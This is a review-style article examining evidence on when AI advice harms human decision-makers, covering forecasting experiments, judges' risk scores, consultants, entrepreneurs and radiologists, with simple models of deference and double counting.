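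In the chat logs, judges with targeted training asked JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text more often than judges without it, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues consider those questions riskier because the answers are harder to check and more likely to contain made-up information. This suggests that judges without targeted training were more likely to get a wrong answer each time they used JudgeGPT, but they also used it much less. The logs record what judges asked, so we can't tell from them whether a wrong answer changed a ruling.

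### American judges with risk scores

When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, many American judges see a statistical risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge can override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and for most of them the overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

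This is evidence of large differences in skill, but it doesn't mean the scores made 90% of judges worse. A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still do better with it than without it. The few judges whose overrides are valuable may have the most to lose if a score leads them to discount what they know, but comparing judges with the algorithm alone can't show whether that happens.

Measuring whether risk scores make judges' decisions worse requires comparing them with decisions made without a score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial that randomised whether a risk score was available to the judge in each case. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than judges did with or without the score. Any such estimate has to account for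 missing outcomes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

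## Which forecasters did worse with AI?

No study has reliably identified a type of forecaster who does worse with AI, but very few have tested for one. The largest experiment gave all its participants some kind of chatbot, so it can't show how they would have done without one. The only study to report a group that did worse is a pilot, and the group had nine people.

### How to score a forecast

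Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single forecast is rarely just right or wrong. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, averaged over all questions:

**Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

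Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, then moves to 90% on an AI's advice. The event doesn't happen, so the forecaster scores 0.81 instead of 0.49.

| | Score at 70% | Score at 90% | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 better |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.32 worse |

The advice may still have been good. Raising a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the expected score whenever the true probability is above 80%, and an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten.

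If the true probability was 70%, the advice was bad and worsened the forecaster's score by 0.04 per question on average. But over six such questions, there is a 42% chance that the forecaster would score better with the bad advice than without it. The average loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 questions. An experiment with a handful of questions is therefore too small to identify which individual forecasters an AI harms.

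### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran the largest experiment on forecasting with LLMs. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead:

- a US index of transport company shares
- the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean
- Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network)
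- the number of commercial flights worldwide
- the number of new AI papers on a preprint site
- the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo. One of these had instructions based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The other, called the "noisy" assistant, had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

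Because the answers were numbers, the researchers measured error as the distance from the true value. To make the questions comparable, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. They also limited the influence of extreme answers.

| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 |
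| Noisy | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Forecasters' errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the noisy assistant. The difference between the two assistants was not significant, although the noisy assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the noisy one overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 471% and the superforecasting one by 20%.

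The question about Bitcoin's hash rate explains part of this odd result. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. People with the noisy assistant gave much higher answers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this result is less certain than the main one.

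The noisy assistant may also have helped because many people had little idea of the right numbers. Even a figure that is 50% too high is useful to someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. It could still mislead people who already had a sensible estimate, and there is some sign of this in the medians, which wild guesses affect much less than averages. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.28 with the noisy assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant. This is the experiment's best sign of harm, but it depends on leaving out the Bitcoin question. When that question was included, the noisy assistant did best on the same measure.

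Schoenegger and colleagues also report that, without the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant reduced accuracy on harder questions, but their figures show a gain, though a smaller one than on easier questions. Only one hard question remained, about refugees and migrants, and average error on it was 0.68 with the noisy assistant and 0.71 in the control group. On the four easier questions, the noisy assistant reduced average error from 0.66 to 0.42.

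The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment can't rule out that people would have done better with no AI at all. The researchers acknowledge this but think it unlikely. The superforecasting assistant could only have done harm on average if the control chatbot had raised people's errors by about 31%, which is hard to believe because that chatbot gave no forecasts.

### Did weaker forecasters gain more?

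Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to help weaker forecasters more. To measure skill, they first asked everyone to estimate the probability of three events, such as US petrol prices passing $4 a gallon, and to guess the other participants' average answer. They classed the half who did better as more skilled. These questions were separate from the six main ones, so regression to the mean can't have created a false link between skill and benefit.

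The two halves' gains differed by only 0.004 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.001 with the noisy one. But each difference has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true difference could be as large as 0.12, more than half the average gain from the superforecasting assistant.

The skill test was also too short to separate good forecasters from poor ones. In the control group, the "more skilled" half had an average error only 0.06 lower than the rest, which could be chance (p = 0.23). So the result is only weak evidence that skill doesn't affect who benefits from AI.

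### Studies with newer models

GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, and there has been little research on people forecasting with newer models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes only two studies in its passage on people forecasting with AI help. One appears to be the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, and the other is a pilot.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which some people did much worse with AI. Teams of three discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket, either without AI or with one of four LLMs, and each person then made their own forecast. Ming afterwards grouped the people who had AI by how they had used it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

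| How people worked | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

Forecasters with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than those without it. But nine of the people with AI scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

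The pilot doesn't establish that AI harmed those nine forecasters. Nobody forecast both with and without AI, so the nine may have been poor forecasters anyway. They could also have come from as few as three teams, whose members discussed the same ten questions and could have made the same mistakes.

The data also show signs of problems. The confidence interval for people without AI implies that their scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. Different teams answered different sets of ten questions, so luck alone should have spread the scores much more widely. Ming acknowledges the low variation. Ming also excluded one participant whose Brier score was negative, which is impossible because the score is an average of squares. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

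A better way to look for harm is to record each person's forecast before and after the advice, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does in an experiment with university students. The first forecast counts for 25% of the score and the final one for 75%, so students have a reason to take both seriously. With enough rounds, this design could show whose forecasts the advice tends to make less accurate.

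AI could also make a crowd of forecasters worse by making its members err in the same direction, so that their errors no longer cancel out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three LLMs from different companies made strongly correlated errors on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus (an average correlation of 0.77). On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, Spiro found no significant sign that the crowd had moved towards the LLMs' answers, beyond its general movement towards the truth. This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the later forecasts date from only about two months after the launch and the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

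### People who adjust or ignore a computer's forecast

Companies have long used software to forecast demand for their products, with staff adjusting the results. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four, but small adjustments often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it, and was more often a change in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

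Fildes and colleagues found that staff sometimes made the software's forecasts worse by adjusting them. The researchers didn't compare the adjusted forecasts with what staff would have predicted without the software, so their results don't show whether the software made staff worse.

In newer field experiments, the value of human adjustments also depended on the situation. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail experiment in which AI alone did best at short-term forecasts under high uncertainty, while human input helped with long-term forecasts in more stable conditions. It also describes a bakery business where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. More accurate forecasts may therefore not be enough to improve the decisions based on them.

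In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which hurt their accuracy. The professionals missed a benefit through underreliance, but this isn't evidence that the advice harmed them.

Forecasters in a geopolitical tournament also gave little weight to a computer's predictions. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared people who saw a statistical model's forecast with a control group who didn't. On average, people gave 86% of the weight to their own view and 14% to the model's. With those weights, someone who believed an event was 60% likely and saw a model forecast of 90% would move only to about 64%.

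Even so, the model may have made people's forecasts worse on at least one question, about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar. As the deadline approached, the control group moved towards the right answer, while people who could see the model's forecast stayed closer to it. Abeliuk and colleagues use this question to illustrate the model's influence, so it doesn't show how often the model made forecasts worse.

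### Overriding an AI that forecasts as well as professionals

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points in summer 2026, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

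The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who answers 50% to every question gets 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and standard LLMs just over 61. Harford cautions that the superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, and that the adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time.

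These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 for superforecasters and the best AI, 0.138 for ordinary people and 0.15 for standard LLMs. An ordinary person who always overrides the best AI would therefore score about 0.04 worse per question than if they had followed it, but no worse than if they had no AI.

A professional who always overrides an equally accurate AI scores the same, on average, as one who always copies it. Both would do better to average the two forecasts:

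**Brier score of the averaged forecast = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × average squared disagreement**

If a professional and an AI both score 0.10 and always disagree by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.10 − ¼ × 0.04 = 0.09. Averaging would still help the professional if the AI were somewhat less accurate, as long as the AI scored below 0.12.

Copying the AI's forecast is riskier, because it makes a forecaster worse whenever the AI is less accurate than they are. Based on ForecastBench figures, a superforecaster who copied a standard LLM would worsen their score from about 0.097 to 0.15. Highly skilled forecasters who defer completely to an ordinary chatbot are therefore the users most likely to be harmed, but no experiment has tested this.

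Forecasters do best when they override the AI only on questions where they know more than it does. Professionals may know more on many questions. In spring 2026 they beat the bots on 64% of questions but still finished almost level, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. But forecasters would have to recognise those questions in advance, which is probably difficult, given that the company staff kept raising forecasts that were already too high.

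## Does expertise protect a user?

Expertise protects a user only if it makes them better at telling right advice from wrong. Skill at the task can increase the risk, because someone who is usually right has more correct answers that bad advice could change. This explains much of the disagreement between studies. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, beginners did worst when the advice was wrong. In the reanalysis of older CAD software and in the law exam study, the best performers seemed to do worse with assistance. In the largest study of radiologists, skill barely predicted who benefited.

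### A model of one decision

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person and an AI each choose one. The person is right with probability *u* and the AI with probability *q*. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong. When the two disagree, the person adopts the AI's answer with probability *a* if the AI is right and *b* if it is wrong. The gain in accuracy is the share of decisions aided minus the share hindered:

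**gain = (1 − u)qa − u(1 − q)b**

In this example, an AI is right 80% of the time and a person gives way to it in half of their disagreements, so *a* and *b* are both 0.5. If the person alone is right 60% of the time, the AI corrects 16 decisions in 100 and makes 6 right ones wrong, a gain of 10 points. If the person alone is right 90% of the time, it corrects 4 and makes 9 wrong, a loss of 5 points.

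When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula simplifies to *a*(*q* − *u*). People who can't tell good advice from bad therefore gain from an AI that is more accurate than they are and lose from one that is less accurate. Following the AI less often makes the loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain.

To avoid a loss, a person must keep *b*/*a* below (1 − *u*)*q* / [*u*(1 − *q*)]. For the person who is right 90% of the time, that limit is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, so they must be at least 2.25 times as likely to accept the AI's answer when it is right as when it is wrong. For the person who is right 60% of the time, the limit is 2.67, so they would gain even if they were twice as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

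As a rough guide, the switching rates in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, 20% and 34%, give a *b*/*a* of 0.59. If this ratio held for everyone, an AI with 80% accuracy would harm people who are right more than about 87% of the time without it.

### Why the studies disagree

An experiment that includes only wrong advice can make beginners seem most at risk, even when experts are the ones who are less accurate with the AI across all cases. Suppose the AI is again right 80% of the time. A beginner who is right 60% of the time alone switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, and an expert who is right 90% of the time alone switches in 50%.

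| | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 12% | 45% |
| Loss when the AI is wrong | 48 points | 45 points |
| Effect over all cases | +16 points | −5 points |

When the AI is wrong, the beginner is far less accurate than the expert and loses slightly more accuracy from using it. But the beginner also makes many more errors that the AI can correct, so only the expert is harmed overall. The mammography experiment with planted errors measured the kind of accuracy in the second row, which can't show who is worse off overall.

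The model also allows for skill not to predict how much a person gains. If people give way in only a tenth of disagreements, a 10-point difference in skill changes the gain by just one point, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Skilled people may also be more selective about when they give way, which would offset their greater risk. The chest X-ray results don't show which explanation is right, if either is.

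### Shared errors and stronger AI

People and AI often find the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. The formula still works if it uses the actual share of each kind of disagreement:

**gain = P(person wrong, AI right) × a − P(person right, AI wrong) × b**

If the expert who is right 90% of the time and the AI that is right 80% of the time make independent errors, both are wrong on 2% of cases, only the AI is right on 8%, and only the expert is right on 18%. If they share more errors and are both wrong on 6%, only the AI is right on 4% and only the expert is right on 14%. The AI can then correct half as many of the expert's errors as before but can still turn most of the same right answers wrong, so the limit on *b*/*a* falls from 0.44 to 0.29.

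Shared errors can therefore turn a small gain into a loss. An expert who accepts 60% of the AI's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones would gain 0.3 points if their errors were independent of the AI's, but would lose 1.1 points with this overlap. Shared errors make harm less likely for people who are less accurate than the AI, because they leave few cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong.

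A stronger AI changes the results much more. Again assuming independent errors, the table shows the gain for a person who defers to the AI in half of all disagreements, and the highest *b*/*a* that avoids a loss.

| Person's accuracy alone | Gain, AI right 80% | Highest safe *b*/*a* | Gain, AI right 95% | Highest safe *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10 | 2.67 | +17.5 | 12.7 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.00 | +7.5 | 4.75 |
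| 90% | −5 | 0.44 | +2.5 | 2.11 |
| 95% | −7.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.00 |

The person who is right 90% of the time could accept all of the stronger AI's wrong answers and only half of its right ones, and still be right slightly more often than without it. Real users would probably also follow a stronger AI more often, which would increase the gains of most people in the table.

There is some evidence that better models help weaker workers more, but it concerns speed. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut task time by 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones.

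In the model, whether AI assistance helps a user depends on how accurate the AI is on the kind of case at hand. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only half the time on unusual cases, and an expert who trusts its overall record could do worse on those cases with the AI than without it.

### Trained tutors and crowd workers

One experiment collected enough data to estimate *a* and *b* for two groups. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific to judge whether comments to students counted as effective praise, such as praise for a student's effort. Participants judged 20 comments without AI and 20 with each of four displays of GPT-4's verdict. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 16 of every 20. The table gives accuracy without AI and with the simplest display, which showed only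 the verdict.

| Cases | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Prolific group alone | Prolific group with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| AI wrong | 48.4% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 24.5% |
| All | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Both groups' errors clearly overlapped with the AI's, since working alone, they were much less accurate on the comments that the AI got wrong. If people changed their answers only to match the AI's verdict, tutors adopted it in about 18% of disagreements when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 40% and 47% for the Prolific group. Both groups therefore seem to have given up right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. Their accuracy still didn't fall on average, because the AI was more accurate than they were.

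Tutors followed the AI less often but showed no sign of being more selective. These estimates are rough because participants saw only four wrong verdicts with each display.

Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors missed out on gains by overriding correct advice. The tutors did reject more correct advice than people without a tutor's training, but the difference between the two groups' overall gains could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The tutors were also no better at the task without AI, so comparing the groups can't show whether being good at the task protects anyone.

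### Consultants given a task that GPT-4 got wrong

Highly skilled professionals can do worse on average with AI when it handles the task badly. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and materials.

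| Group | Consultants | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 125 | 60.0% |

If GPT-4 always gave the wrong answer, *q* is zero and the gain in the model is −*ub*. The results then imply that consultants who would have been right alone accepted its wrong answer about 16% of the time, or 29% if they also received the overview. They rejected most of the bad advice but still lost accuracy because there was no good advice to make up for it.

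This is good evidence of harm, since the researchers assigned the groups at random and included a group without AI. But it covers only one task, which they chose because GPT-4 would do poorly on it. The model dates from spring 2023, and a newer one might well pick up the details in the interview notes.

The results don't show whether skill or experience protected consultants from doing worse with GPT-4. Consultants who had solved a similar problem without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to get this one right, and those with shorter tenure were about 12 points less likely. But those figures combine all three groups, and the researchers would have had to compare the effect of GPT-4 between types of consultant to answer the question.

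The other half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Using GPT-4 raised the quality of their work by about 30% or more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that consultants who scored in the bottom half on an earlier task improved most. However, they measure improvement by comparing scores on that earlier task with later scores using AI, so regression to the mean would exaggerate how much more the bottom half improved than the top half.

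### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

In a trial with small business owners, weaker performers did worse with AI (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4-based AI adviser on WhatsApp or a business training guide, then tracked profits and revenues through surveys.

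The AI had no detectable effect on average. It lowered performance by nearly 10% among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been below the median before the trial, and may have raised it by more than 15% among those above the median. The loss remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.02), but the gain was not significant (p = 0.09). The difference in effect between the two groups was significant.

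Otis and colleagues compared weaker performers who had the AI with weaker performers who didn't, so regression to the mean can't explain this result. They also planned the comparison before the trial. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that AI harmed a particular type of user, although the business guide may have helped some people in the control group.

Low profits aren't the same as a low *u*, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the model, in which weaker users usually have the most to gain. The owner of a struggling shop may be right to leave prices alone, and an AI that suggests a discount could lead them to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Entrepreneurs also received many suggestions and decided which to act on, so the results depended heavily on how well they chose.

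*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, suggests that the difference between stronger and weaker performers came from their ability to judge which advice to follow. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising. Stronger performers chose ideas that suited their businesses. One internet café owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

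This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the loss itself. It comes largely from how entrepreneurs described the changes they had made. The researchers had planned to test seven possible mechanisms with survey questions, including management practices and use of technology, but none showed a significant effect after correction. Stronger performers may also have had more money to carry out good ideas.

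### Which kind of expertise predicts the effect?

"Expertise" can mean skill at the task, skill at judging advice, years of experience or familiarity with AI. Of these, skill at the task has the most evidence behind it as a predictor, but it mainly predicts who gains less from AI assistance.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. AI raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. With split sampling, people whose skill was one standard deviation higher gained about two percentage points less from AI.

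Calibration, the match between someone's confidence and their accuracy, also predicted the gain. Among equally skilled people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. Skilled people with poor calibration gained the least, though still about three points. This fits the model, because the AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

Martin found a similar pattern in data on 227 radiologists. Skill alone only weakly predicted the gain from AI (p = 0.052). When the analysis included both skill and calibration, the gain was 0.7 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of skill and 0.5 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration. By these estimates, skilled but poorly calibrated radiologists would lose about 0.7 points with AI.

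That possible loss needs testing in new data. Martin didn't register the analysis in advance, and calibration alone didn't predict the gain (p = 0.96). The link between calibration and the gain was no longer significant when calibration was measured in more detail. Neither skill nor calibration was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match those in the earlier study by Yu and colleagues.

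Calibration may also predict the gain because better-calibrated people tend to be less confident, which has little to do with how well they judge advice. About 80% of the people in the photograph experiment were overconfident, and among overconfident people of equal skill, the better calibrated are the less confident. Less confident people may follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is better than they are. Caplin and colleagues found that less confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was wrong, while more confident people did relatively worse where it was right. Low confidence could therefore be a disadvantage with a weaker AI.

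People who consider themselves experts may therefore be less open to advice without being better at judging it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites studies in which experts tended to reject even superior recommendations and novices tended to follow poor ones. Its own research defines experts as people who rate their own expertise highly, with or without professional training. In the model, rejecting more advice of every kind lowers both *a* and *b*. This protects people only if the AI would harm them, and they lose part of the gain if it would help.

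There is little evidence that years of experience predict whether AI helps or harms a user. They didn't predict who gained in the largest radiology study. The mammography experiment with planted errors didn't measure how readers performed without AI, so it can't show whether AI made them worse.

Familiarity with AI has not been shown to protect users either. In Kenya, entrepreneurs who used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial showed no detectable difference in response from the others (p = 0.52). The consultants who received GPT-4 and an overview of prompting did worse than those who received GPT-4 alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

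Skill at judging advice is the most direct protection in the model, but there is little evidence so far that it predicts outcomes, because researchers usually infer the skill from how people used the same advice they are studying. In theory, its effects could be large. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models workers who differ in their ability to check AI output. Most workers end up near a single level of skill if everyone checks equally well, but the workforce can split into a high-skill group and a low-skill group if skilled workers check better.

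How often people follow advice may also not show how well they judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed right advice in 68% of trials under one condition and 77% under another. They also followed wrong advice more often, in 56% of trials under the first condition and 65% under the second. Participants were more willing to follow the AI under the second condition, but no better at telling when it was right.

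Researchers could test whether this skill predicts harm by measuring *a* and *b* for each person and using split sampling, but they would need many cases per person. If their errors are independent, a person who is right 90% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time disagree on about 26 cases in 100. The AI is right in only eight of those, so even a 100-case test would give a very imprecise estimate of how often an expert accepts good advice.

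## Why do people follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

People can follow wrong advice because they treat an AI's answer as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. They can reject right advice because they give their own judgment too much weight. In a large experiment, radiologists made both mistakes. Counting the same evidence twice can make someone less accurate than they would be alone, while ignoring good advice only means they miss a chance to improve. People may also read too much into a lack of warnings, stick to the first answer they see, or stop gathering information too early.

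### When the software marks nothing

CAD software can mislead mammogram readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reports two follow-up experiments that used the same set of mammograms, with many cancers the software had missed. Twenty readers using CAD caught 61% of all the cancers, while a similar group without it caught 73%. On cancers where the software had marked nothing, readers caught 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

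The researchers planned the second experiment after seeing the results of the first, so participants weren't randomly assigned to use CAD, and the two groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers also cite a study by Taplin and colleagues in which the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they caught more of the visible cancers that the software marked and fewer of those it didn't.

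Readers who use CAD may search less carefully. They may also notice a suspicious area and take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. Or they may become less willing to recall a patient even before they check the marks, because they expect the software to catch anything serious.

Detailed reports from the earlier experiment with 50 readers suggest that reduced search is only part of the explanation. Readers often noticed a cancer both with and without CAD but rated it as more suspicious when they could see the software's mark. CAD therefore changed how they judged what they saw as well as where they looked. The product's label carried a warning against dismissing a finding because the software hadn't marked it, but readers may do this without realising it.

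Readers have some reason to feel reassured when this software leaves no mark. In one study it placed about two false marks on each case, so a film with no marks stood out. But the software tended to miss the same cancers that readers found difficult, so its marks were least informative where readers most needed help.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer that someone sees before making up their own mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, so anchoring is the natural explanation for the difference.

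Anchoring on an AI's answer is harder to identify, because the answer usually contains information and moving towards it may be sensible. The finding that physicians defer more to an LLM when they see its suggestion first is consistent with anchoring, but people who see the suggestion first may also think less for themselves.

Any anchoring on an AI's estimate seems to be short-lived. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 33 radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

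### How radiologists weigh an AI's estimate

Those 33 radiologists were part of the 227-person experiment whose data Yu and Martin later analysed. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their errors by 4%.

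Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian. This is an imaginary person who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory and knows how reliable each source is and how much the sources overlap. The comparison uses odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

**log odds with the AI = *d* × log odds alone + *b* × strength of the AI's evidence**

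The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which it should multiply the odds. For the ideal Bayesian, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the strength includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows.

The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight (*b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88). They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The version of the model with both errors fitted the data far better than versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

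Ignoring the overlap can mislead a radiologist, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious X-ray estimates a 40% chance. The AI estimates 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will become more worried and, with the measured weights, raise the estimate from 40% to about 50%. But if the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays this suspicious, 30% is reassuring, and the ideal Bayesian would lower the estimate below 40%.

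The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, while the ideal Bayesian would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap should affect the estimate. Error is the distance, in percentage points, from the judgment of five experts, so a negative change is an improvement.

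| Expected result of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI | Change for an ideal Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The radiologists' gains and losses almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, while the ideal Bayesian's error falls by nearly 8 points. The radiologists missed a large possible gain, given that their average error was 22 points.

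Regression to the mean may have affected the table, because the researchers sorted the readings partly by the same unassisted estimates they used as the baseline. The same problem affects their finding that AI harmed radiologists who were confident that a condition was absent. It doesn't affect the results sorted by the AI's estimate. Radiologists became more accurate when that estimate was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the uncertain middle range. An ideal Bayesian would not lose accuracy in either case.

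Giving the AI too little weight can't explain those losses. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who allows for the overlap, and whose only mistake is underweighting the AI, never makes worse decisions with it than without it. The researchers hadn't preregistered the model, so it needs testing on new data. The weights also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI.

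### When double counting does net harm

Whether double counting makes a person worse overall depends on how much new information the AI brings. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who estimates an unknown number from a set of equally useful clues. The AI reports the average of its own clues, some of which the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats all its clues as new, and so counts the shared ones twice.

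Suppose the person has ten clues, plus background knowledge worth another ten. The table gives the expected squared error, scaled so that the person's error when working alone is 0.500.

| AI's clues | Clues the person already has | Error with ideal use of the AI | Error with double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.493 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.474 | 0.511 |

With little overlap, the person gains despite double counting. When the person already has four of the AI's five clues, the AI makes them worse, although an ideal user would still gain slightly. Harm requires that the person already has more than half of the AI's clues, and that the AI is weak enough:

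**AI's clues < (2 × overlap − 1) × (person's clues + background knowledge)**

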